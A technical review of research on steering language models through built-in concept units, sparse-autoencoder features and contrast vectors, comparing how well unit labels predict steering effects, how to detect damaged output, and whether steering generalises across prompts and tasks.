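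Much like codebooks, this method avoids searching for a strength, because each neuron's value comes from the data. Someone still has to choose how many neurons to force on, and the results get worse if the number is too high. The method also shows that steering doesn't require neurons with a single meaning. Many of the 200 neurons probably respond to other things as well, but if those things differ from neuron to neuron, birds may be the only thing that all of them promote.

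### Units just before the output

Codes in attention heads affect the text through all the later blocks, so the effect of activating one is hard to predict. Some built-in designs avoid this problem by placing the units at the end of the network, where each unit's effect on the next token follows directly from the weights.

A Backpack language model has several "sense vectors" for every word in its vocabulary. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) gives the formula for the vector from which the model predicts the next word:

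o = Σ α C(x)

The sum runs over every sense C(x) of every word x so far, and a transformer calculates the weights α, which are never negative. The model multiplies o by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next word. Suppose one sense of "bank" adds 1 to the score of "loan" and nothing to the score of "river". Tripling its weight increases that 1 to 3, which multiplies the odds of "loan" over "river" by e², or about 7.4.

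In *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023), topic control starts from a list of words about the topic. Hewitt and colleagues rank the senses by how much they raise the probability of those words, then increase the weights of the top-ranked ones. They lower the weights back to normal as the topic appears in the text, whereas the topic codes in a codebook model stay on until the end of the text.

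They generated 500 texts per topic at a range of strengths and used a classifier to decide which were on topic. Control was at least as strong as with Plug-and-Play Language Models, a much slower method that uses gradients to adjust an ordinary transformer as it generates text. But the unmodified transformer scored higher than the Backpack on MAUVE, a measure of the quality and diversity of generated text. Here too, building the units into the model seems to reduce performance to some extent.

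*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives each concept its own neuron in a layer just before the output. Setting the "sport" neuron to a high value should make the model write about sport. Sun and colleagues found that this worked far better when training included an adversarial step, without which steering was close to random.

The likely reason is that the rest of the network also carried information about the topic. The model could use that information instead of the "sport" neuron, which would still detect sport but have little influence on the text. Building a labelled unit into the network does not ensure that the network will depend on it.

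### Steerling-8B

The largest recent example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next token. Another model labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Each concept has a vector K and an activity k between 0 and 1, and Steerling predicts tokens from the sum

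h̄ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + û + ε

Here û is the contribution of a further set of concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever the concepts leave out. The sum resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error, except that Steerling was trained with this structure and the labels came before the units. Dropping ε would force every prediction through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. In the "mid-trained" version, which went through a second stage of training, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of what determines a token's score.

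To steer, they add a multiple γ of a concept's direction at every masked token, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. They set γ separately for each concept:

γ = τ / (largest increase in any token's score per unit of the direction)

The target τ is the same for all concepts. With τ = 5, a direction that can raise a score by 0.5 gets a strength of 10, and one that can raise it by 2 gets 2.5. This removes the search for each concept's strength without making the units on/off, though someone still has to choose τ.

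Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Their combined score was the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
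| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought in the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting produced better text. With steering, the mid-trained model's combined score almost matches the prompting score. That comparison is unfair, though, because Madsen and colleagues give a prompting score only for the pretrained model, and prompting may also work better on the mid-trained one.

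Combining averages also hides failures. Suppose one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, although each text failed on one measure. Calculating the harmonic mean for each text first, as AxBench does, gives 0. The steered scores fall to 0.843 for the pretrained model and 0.963 for the mid-trained one when calculated this way. They are still not comparable with AxBench scores, because Steerling did not have to follow an unrelated instruction.

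For about a third of the concepts, steering the pretrained model did not activate the corresponding unit at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. It may also be because K has a defined role only at the end of the network, and the same direction may mean something else in the earlier layers where they add it.

They responded by training the model to be steerable. In short phases of mid-training, they added a concept's direction at tokens related to the concept and rewarded the model for activating the unit and giving more probability to words typical of the concept. In a separate test of this training, the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

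This training is useful for control, but it weakens steering as a test of what a unit encodes. If researchers train a model to write about dragons whenever they add the dragon direction, getting text about dragons shows only that the training worked. The model may not use this direction when it writes about dragons without steering.

It is also hard to tell how much the concept units reduce performance. The mid-trained Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. All six were trained with at least twice as much computation, so the gap can't be attributed to the units alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the units, and conclude that the reduction stays small and does not grow with scale. But the units make up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling,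 so results from the small models may not hold for Steerling.

### The missing comparison

No published work seems to compare discrete codes with sparse-autoencoder features on the same steering task. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compares only how sparse autoencoders and vector quantization work. It also makes an autoencoder's features discrete after training, by recording which one is most active, so the two approaches overlap somewhat.

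The existing steering results can't settle the question, because AxBench is a much harder test than the one used for codes, and the models also differed in size and training.

A fair test could start with two copies of the same fine-tuned model. Researchers would add codebooks to the attention heads of one copy and train it further. They would give the other copy the same further training without codebooks, then fit sparse autoencoders to the outputs of the same heads. They would choose the units for each topic by the same rule in both copies, such as activity on more than half of a text's tokens, and tune both interventions on separate prompts.

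They would then compare how often the topic appears in equally fluent texts, using a third model to measure fluency. They should also report each copy's fluency without steering, because the codebook model may start out worse. A third condition, with codes fitted to the frozen model and the reconstruction error added back, would show whether any advantage comes from the units being discrete or from training the network to use them.

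## Why does a unit sometimes do something other than its label says?

A label usually describes the text on which a unit is active, but the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond when someone forces the unit on. Training does not make that effect match the label. In one test on a small model, steering with randomly chosen features moved the text towards the label only 6% of the time. Labels are much more reliable for features that closely match a common topic, and researchers can filter out many poor features by checking how they affect the next token.

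In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's label can easily fail to match its steering effect because each feature has two vectors. The vector w determines when the feature is active, and the label comes from the texts that activate it. Steering adds the other vector, the direction d, to the model's activation. Jørgensen and Hansen note in *Steering LLMs?* that w may reflect more than the concept, so they treat d as the feature's representation of the concept.

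Each code has a single vector, which the codebook both compares with the activation and adds to the sum. This removes one source of mismatch, but later layers can still use a code for something its label leaves out. In the state machine, some late codes that seemed to represent particular states may instead have represented a set of likely next digits.

### Detecting a word is different from producing it

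Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. To tell them apart, they need a list of tokens that go with each feature. They get it from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the direction d and skips all the layers in between:

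scores = Uᵀ LN(d)

LN rescales the vector, and the matrix U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens make up the feature's list.

The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens in its list. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 passages in which the feature is strongly active and pick out the token in each on which it is most active:

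input score = share of these tokens that are in the list

The output score measures whether forcing the feature on makes the listed tokens more likely. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the activity of the most active feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the possible next tokens and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

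Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature forced on minus P without it.

The rank makes little difference to the output score, which is roughly the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is at least 0.999.

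Two features from Gemma 2 show the contrast. One, in layer 8, has a list of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Weak and medium steering had no visible effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has a list of forms of "hair", but its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. With this feature on, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, although none of the tokens that activated the feature most were in its list. It may be active on words that tend to come before "hair", in which case a label based on those words would miss its effect on the output.

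Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, though the evidence is a scatter plot without a percentage.

Even those few often produced a word related to the top word on their list instead of that word itself. A feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and a feature for "long" made it write "term". Apparently, activating a feature that detects a word can make the model write whatever usually follows that word.

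A feature with a low output score may still be able to steer. The score covers only the token right after a fixed prompt, where a word about dragons or football would be out of place, and the list doesn't account for what later layers do to the direction. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and had a very strong effect, although features at that depth in Gemma tend to score low on both measures.

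### What choosing features by their output gained

Arad and colleagues retested the features from AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and dropped those with low output scores. The table gives AxBench's overall score.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| all, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| all, in the new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
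| output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered features' scores with the scores Wu and colleagues reported in AxBench. The strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. It is unclear why their unfiltered scores were already so much higher than those in AxBench. Arad and colleagues suggest that they drew different requests or that the language model judging the answers is unstable.

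With the strictest filter, the features scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) but lower at layer 20 (0.546 against 0.630), and prompting scored far higher than both, at 1.07. The comparison is also biased toward the features, because dropping a feature removes its concept from their average, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, confirmed that selection helps in a larger set of autoencoders. They trained 90 of them on three models and scored the features on AxBench's scale. They also tried a selection rule of their own, based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in the next token. For the k most probable tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, they calculate

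C = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) / k

They force the feature on, recalculate C, and prefer features that change it the most in either direction.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply only 13% to 41%. They also tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept whichever steered best, which may have inflated the result.

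They interpret a lower C as more confidence, which is often wrong. With k = 2 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give a C of 1.06, while 0.8 and 0.1 give 1.26, although the model is more certain in the second case. This does not affect which features they select, because they use only the size of the change in C. But the selection rule does not use the label, so a feature that made every text about tennis could pass with the label "baseball". AxBench then tests whether the selected features have the effect their labels describe.

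Choosing features by their activity alone may also miss part of a concept, because an autoencoder often splits one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features ranked highest by activity was not the best choice for any of the several steering methods and tasks tested. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a detector for the desired behaviour were about equally effective for steering, which suggests that adding the concept's other features would help.

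### Do clearer labels predict better steering?

Researchers noticed the gap between labels and effects before they had sparse autoencoders to test. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that Jing Huang and colleagues examined language-model explanations of single neurons in 2023 and found that changing a neuron rarely had the effect its explanation implied, even when the explanation was high-confidence.

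One remedy, which Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to base the label on the output. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the group showed that labels based on inputs do not capture a feature's causal effect. Arad and colleagues add that the group measured this effect by projecting features into the vocabulary, as the logit lens does. A projection can still mislead. The top word in the layer 8 feature's projection is "primary", but the feature makes the model write "school".

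Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with clearer labels are also better for steering. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The share of correct predictions was the interpretability score. They compared this score with the steering score using Kendall's rank coefficient, which averages over all pairs of autoencoders, counting a pair as +1 if the more interpretable one also steers better and −1 if it steers worse. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

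The link was strongest (0.54) in autoencoders with about 50 features active per token. It was slightly negative in those with 520 or 820 active features, but each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders, too few to distinguish the result from zero.

After Wang and colleagues selected features by the change in confidence, the coefficient was −0.07. They conclude that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the most effective features. Their measurement doesn't support that, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score afterwards. An autoencoder that steered well to begin with has less room to gain. The result also concerns whole autoencoders, so features with clearer labels could still steer better than others within the same autoencoder.

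In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) picked 300 features at random from an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small model. They had a language model label the features, then steered with each one on three prompts. Another language model judged the steered text closer to the label than the unsteered text in 57 of 900 cases, or 6.3%. Because each feature was tried on three prompts, between 19 and 57 of the 300 features succeeded at least once.

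Some of the failures may be due to the test. Jedryszek and Crook used the same steering strength for every feature and relied on a single judge, and their 70-million-parameter model has limited ability to write about anything. But the labels did not help much in finding the features that worked. The rank correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success was only 0.06.

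Jedryszek and Crook then trained a second autoencoder with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights. Steering matched the label in 72 of 555 cases (13.0%), and the correlation rose to 0.14. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the features. They sampled 300 of the remaining features and excluded 115 that did not get a valid label. If those count as failures, the success rate is 8%, not much above the original 6.3%.

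The penalty also made features more reproducible. By a strict criterion, autoencoders that started from different random values shared about 35% of their usable features when trained with the penalty, compared with fewer than 2% without it. This suggests that many features in an ordinary autoencoder depend partly on chance during training, so there is little reason to expect each to have a distinct role in the model.

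### One feature at several strengths

Even if a feature passes a steering test, its label may fit only at the strength tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore test a grid of vectors and steering strengths. Each vector they add to the residual stream is one feature's direction, the sum of several features' directions, or a random direction. The strengths, c, are both positive and negative. The tests used instruction-following versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, c ranged from −1,000 to +1,000, and the average activation on the prompts had a length of about 1,577.

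They looked for features that were more active when a model answered open-ended personal questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions. One such feature in Qwen was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active on answers that began with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label is right, disclaimers should become rarer at negative strengths and stay common at positive ones.

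The table shows results for eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", each answered 12 times at every strength. Vocabulary is the variety of words relative to unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if its vocabulary is varied and it never repeats a sequence of five words.

| Strength c | Disclaimer | Flagged by the usual checks | Vocabulary | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
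| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Contemplative words rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words. But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and many repeated phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. So the feature has a second effect in Qwen, but it appears mostly in damaged text.

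The evidence is better for a Gemma feature whose label combined self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Vocabulary was 98% of normal, and 89% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but most of the answers must have contained both. The label is incomplete because it omits the shift to "we", but it isn't wrong, since pushing the feature down did reduce disclaimers.

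The Qwen label may have been poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the same kind of unsteered passages to two language models. Both labelled them as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Given that label, a contemplative voice at +500 is roughly what one would expect. The passages came only from answers generated in the experiment, mostly to personal questions, so a wider range of text might have produced a better original label.

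A drop in the expected words may only mean that the text has broken down, so it isn't enough to show a second effect. Another Qwen feature, for metaphysical questions, made philosophical words more common at first but almost eliminated them at +1,000, where 89% of the texts were loops or word salad. By contrast, a feature for humans creating art raised the share of texts with philosophical words from 50% to 99% at +500, and it did little damage to the text even at +1,000.

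Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a fixed rule to all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features and found no further convincing case of a feature that changes its effect. They don't conclude that such features are rare, because Qwen's text had usually broken down before its style could change. They did not run the same search on Gemma or Llama, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

### Damaged text that passes the usual checks

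The usual automatic checks would have missed the damage at +500 in Qwen, because they don't catch text that keeps repeating the same few phrases. They only flag a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They divided the average for steered texts by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts, because a recipe repeats more words than an essay. When they steered Qwen with three features at +500, the average ratio on practical requests fell to 0.35 of the unsteered average. None of those texts was intact, but the usual checks didn't flag any of them.

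Vocabulary alone is not sufficient either, because random words are also varied. With another set of features, the checks flagged 54% of the texts even though their vocabulary was more varied than normal.

Perplexity, which Zheng and colleagues used to judge fluency, can make broken text look more fluent than coherent text. The unsteered model may give repeated phrases a high probability because they are easy to predict, and give a coherent but unexpected style a low one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found one feature that made Qwen write strings like "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings" with a comma after every word. The average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity) was only about 1.3 times its normal value for this text, compared with 6.8 times for the contemplative answers, some of which were fluent.

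In topic control, adding the three checks or perplexity to a word search would therefore not reliably catch repetitive text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have not compared their thresholds with human ratings, so someone still needs to read a sample of the texts.

### Pushing several features down together

A feature may also have a role that shows up only when other features change with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen features, labeled for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder, at −500 each while the model handled practical requests. Steering one feature at a time left the recipes and instructions readable. When they steered all three together, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with made-up words and codes, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". The explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure". A search for such codes flagged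 7 of 72 texts.

They conclude that the features can substitute for one another, but that the model needs at least some of them to write meaningful content. If so, the label "philosophy of mind" is misleading, because the feature also helps the model write soup recipes.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because steering with three features changes the activation more than steering with one at the same strength. The three Qwen feature vectors each have length 1 and their sum has length 1.91, so steering with all three at −500 moves the activation about as far as steering with one at −955. The fair comparison is therefore with one feature at about −1,000. At that strength, the philosophy feature produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the three together at −500, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

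In Llama, the size of the change explains most of the damage at negative strengths. Three features at −10 broke 21% of the answers to practical requests, while one feature at −10 broke none. But one feature at −17.9, a change as large as the three combined, broke 12.5% and reduced the vocabulary as much as the three did. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen accept that only part of the effect of combining features remains once the sizes match.

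Steering at a negative strength also does more than switch a feature off. A philosophy feature should hardly be active in a soup recipe, so subtracting a large multiple of its direction gives the later layers an activation they would not normally receive. Setting the three features to zero would better test whether the model depends on them.

The choice of features did make a difference, though. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated the test with five other sets of three features that were active in ordinary answers, matched for size. None of the 360 texts contained the codes, so the damage from the original three features was unusual in kind. It was not the most damage, since the usual checks flagged 4% of the texts for the original features and between 8% and 54% for each of the other sets.

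### Comparing features with random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured how much each intervention lengthened and rotated the activation so that they could match random directions to the features in size. In Qwen, the philosophy feature at −1,000, the three features at −500 and random directions at −1,000 all made the activation 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.64.

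The table compares interventions of roughly equal size. The Qwen figures cover all requests, while the figures for the other models cover only the practical requests.

| Model | Intervention | Flagged by the usual checks | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | one feature, −1,000 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Qwen | three features, −500 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen | random, −1,000 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Gemma | three features, +200 | 58.3% | 0.40 |
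| Gemma | random, +345 | 1.7% | – |
| Llama | one feature, −17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Llama | three features, −10 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| Llama | random, −17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

In Gemma and Llama, the features did far more damage than random directions. In Qwen, random directions did about as much overall damage as the philosophy feature, but the kind of damage differed. The made-up codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three features, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions, and most of those six were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". In a smaller run, 31 of 40 recipes written under random directions still had a proper structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil.

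Steering Qwen in a random direction cut its vocabulary by a third, so a random direction is not a neutral baseline. Researchers who steered only with the philosophy feature and measured only vocabulary could easily have credited the feature with an effect that any change of that size would have had. The random control also needs many directions, because a single one may be unusually harmful or harmless. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 in the main Qwen comparison and five in the other models.

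For topic steering, random directions are most useful for judging side effects, such as how much of the model's loss of fluency is due to the topic and how much would also occur with a random direction.

### Labels that do predict the effect

Jørgensen and Hansen's results seem to contradict much of this evidence. Activating the features they matched to forum tags produced the tagged topic almost as reliably as prompting did. They used the output score as one of their filters and were surprised that leaving it out made only a modest difference.

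Arad and colleagues, however, conclude that a feature's activity on the input does little to predict how well it steers. The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of activity. The input score concerns single tokens, such as "primary", while Jørgensen and Hansen, like Tamkin and colleagues, looked for activity over a whole text. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball is active at many points where the next word will also be about baseball, so the model could plausibly use it both to recognise the topic and to stay on it. There is no similar reason to expect a feature that detects one word to make the model produce that word again.

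How the features were selected also explains part of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches, and only for common tags. They suggest that popular topics are more likely to have their own feature, because an autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error most by learning what occurs often. Jedryszek and Crook chose features at random from a much smaller model. A 6% success rate for random features is compatible with a high rate for the best topic features, which matter more for steering.

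A label based on inputs can accurately describe a feature's causal effect even if the feature was selected without testing its effect on outputs. But we know this only because Jørgensen and Hansen later steered with the features and scored the results.

### A checklist for activation tests

- **Write the label from varied text.** The "AI self-disclaimer" label came from a narrow set of answers, and independent labellers described similar passages differently.
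- **State in advance which words or topics should become more common, and which should not.** The feature for "contact" produced "lenses", which someone could easily have counted as a success after the fact.
- **Check the effect on the next token, but don't reject a feature on that basis alone.** The "primary" feature had almost no effect on its own listed words, while a topic feature may need a whole story to show what it does.
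- **Try several strengths, both positive and negative.** The Gemma feature's "we" voice appeared only when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the feature down.
- **Include requests that have nothing to do with the topic.** The damage from the three Qwen features was clearest in recipes and repair instructions.
- **Compare with many random directions of the same size, and with other real features.** In Qwen, random directions reduced the vocabulary as much as the philosophy feature did.
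- **Match the total size of the change when comparing one feature with several.** In Llama, most of the apparent effect of combining features disappeared at equal size.
- **Measure repetition and vocabulary, and read some of the texts.** The usual checks passed every contemplative answer at +500, though only one in eight was intact.
- **Report how many units were candidates, how they were chosen and which topics dropped out.** Success rates for random features and for the 50 best matches answer different questions, and a filter that removes difficult concepts raises the average by itself.

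## Does steering that works on one input work on others?

Steering that works on one input doesn't reliably work on others. In tests on 40 datasets, steering vectors had the intended effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. For several datasets, the effect was reversed on almost half of the questions. That result and much of the other evidence come from contrast vectors, such as the wedding vector, which are differences between activations on contrasting texts. There is less evidence on codes and features, and it is more mixed. One or a few features can set the language of a model's output on more than one task, but features steer poorly towards kinds of writing that the model doesn't already tend to produce.

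### What the codebook experiments covered

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 preprint that they studied one artificial dataset and two collections of English text, and that topic was the only property of natural text they tried to control. They leave sentiment, style and logical flow to later research.

The preprint also shows few kinds of prompt. Every steered children's story in it begins "Once upon a time", and one of the Wikipedia prompts is closely related to the topic it was steered toward. With the movie codes active, "The novel was published" led to a text about a film, with a director and a cast. Articles about novels often mention film adaptations, so this prompt already made a film fairly likely. Steering an article on an unrelated subject, such as a beetle, toward film would be a harder test.

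Another reason for caution is that one layer can hold different information at different positions in a sequence, as Tamkin and colleagues noticed in the state-machine experiment. For example, an MLP layer may hold the current state when processing a state's second digit, but the previous state and the new digit when processing the next state's first digit. They therefore caution against saying that a layer or head "stores" a concept, because its role can depend on the context.

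A code may have its labelled meaning only at some positions, which matters for steering. For example, forcing on a state code at the first digit of a state would displace the information about the digit the model had just read. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem in the state machine by swapping codes at matching positions, but they activated the topic codes at every token, including those where the network would normally use other codes. Steering only at tokens where a topic code would plausibly be active might do less damage, and the state machine would be a good place to test this because the correct predictions are known.

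### From one prompt to another

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much a contrast vector's effect varies between prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it flatters the user or believes that humans are watching it. Each question pairs an option that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. They made each vector from the difference between the model's activations on the two options, then added it at the last token of new questions.

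Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, the difference between two scores shows which token it prefers. Tan and colleagues used

m = score of the option that shows the behaviour − score of the other option

They calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values. Its slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means raising the strength by 1 raises m by 2, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

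An average slope can hide failures. If the slope is 2 on half of the questions and −1 on the rest, the average is 0.5, which looks like a weak success even though the vector works backwards on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes on some questions in every dataset. In some datasets, the questions formed two separate clusters, and the vector steered the model in the wrong direction on one of them.

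The position of the answer explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether (A) or (B) showed the behaviour so that the vector wouldn't simply encode one of the letters, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was (A), and others when it was (B). For yes-or-no questions, it also mattered which word showed the behaviour. The letter bias can't affect topic steering in stories, which have no option letters, but it shows that balanced examples don't guarantee a vector that represents only the intended concept. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

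Steering may also fail to change an answer even when the slope is positive. Suppose two questions both have a slope of 1, but m starts at −0.5 for the first and −3 for the second. At a strength of 1.5, m rises to 1 and −1.5, respectively. If the model chooses only between the two options, the probability of the target answer rises from 38% to 73% for the first question, but only from 5% to 18% for the second. The model's preferred answer changes only on the first question, although both have the same steerability.

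To test the effect of the prompt directly, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, or before the user's question. They made a vector under one kind of prompt and used it under another. They then divided its steerability by that of a vector made under the second kind of prompt:

relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with a vector made for the new prompt

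A value of 0.8 means the transferred vector has 80% of the effect of one made for the new prompt. The ratio distinguishes a vector that transfers badly from a behaviour that is hard to steer under the new prompt with any vector of this kind.

Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under the new ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, where 1 would mean that the datasets stayed in the same order. But steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The correlation compares averages over whole datasets, so a high value doesn't show that steering works on each question.

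Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so the difference in behaviour explains only a small part of the variation. Tan and colleagues still consider this pattern a problem, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

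*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the activations that help predict whether a contrast vector will be reliable. One is how closely each pair's difference in activations aligns with the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. The paper measures this alignment by cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs.

For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). The steering vector is the same in both cases, but the agreement is 0.98 in the first and 0.45 in the second. In the second case, averaging cancels out most of what distinguishes the two sides of each pair, so the vector describes any single example poorly. The other predictor is how clearly the activations for the two kinds of text form separate groups. A researcher can calculate both predictors without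 generating any steered text. One could adapt the agreement measure to a learned feature by comparing each difference with the feature's direction.

These results come from contrast vectors, so they are weak evidence of how often a topic code would fail. A multiple-choice answer depends on one token, while a dragon code can influence a story at hundreds of tokens. But the codebook results are also averages. If the 65% success rate for dragons came from a mixture of openings, the codes might work almost every time with some openings and hardly ever with others.

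### From one task to another

Tan and colleagues name the multiple-choice format as a limit of their study. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) evaluates steering vectors on free-form summaries. Summaries are a demanding test of topic control because they should contain only what is in the source. For example, steering a summary of an article about a city's budget towards football could usefully highlight the money for a new stadium, or it could make the model invent a match. A search for football words would count both as successes, so a fair test also has to check the summary against the source.

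In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used single sparse-autoencoder features to steer models towards topics unrelated to the request. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and added a randomly chosen feature's direction at every generated token. They excluded abstract features and any that the request itself activated. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100 on average. A language model scored answers on how well they dealt with the request and avoided the feature's topic.

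Sometimes the model broke off an off-topic answer and started again. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly correct explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

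The table shows how often this happened in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses with a restart that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| steered, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| steered, with 26 other features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |

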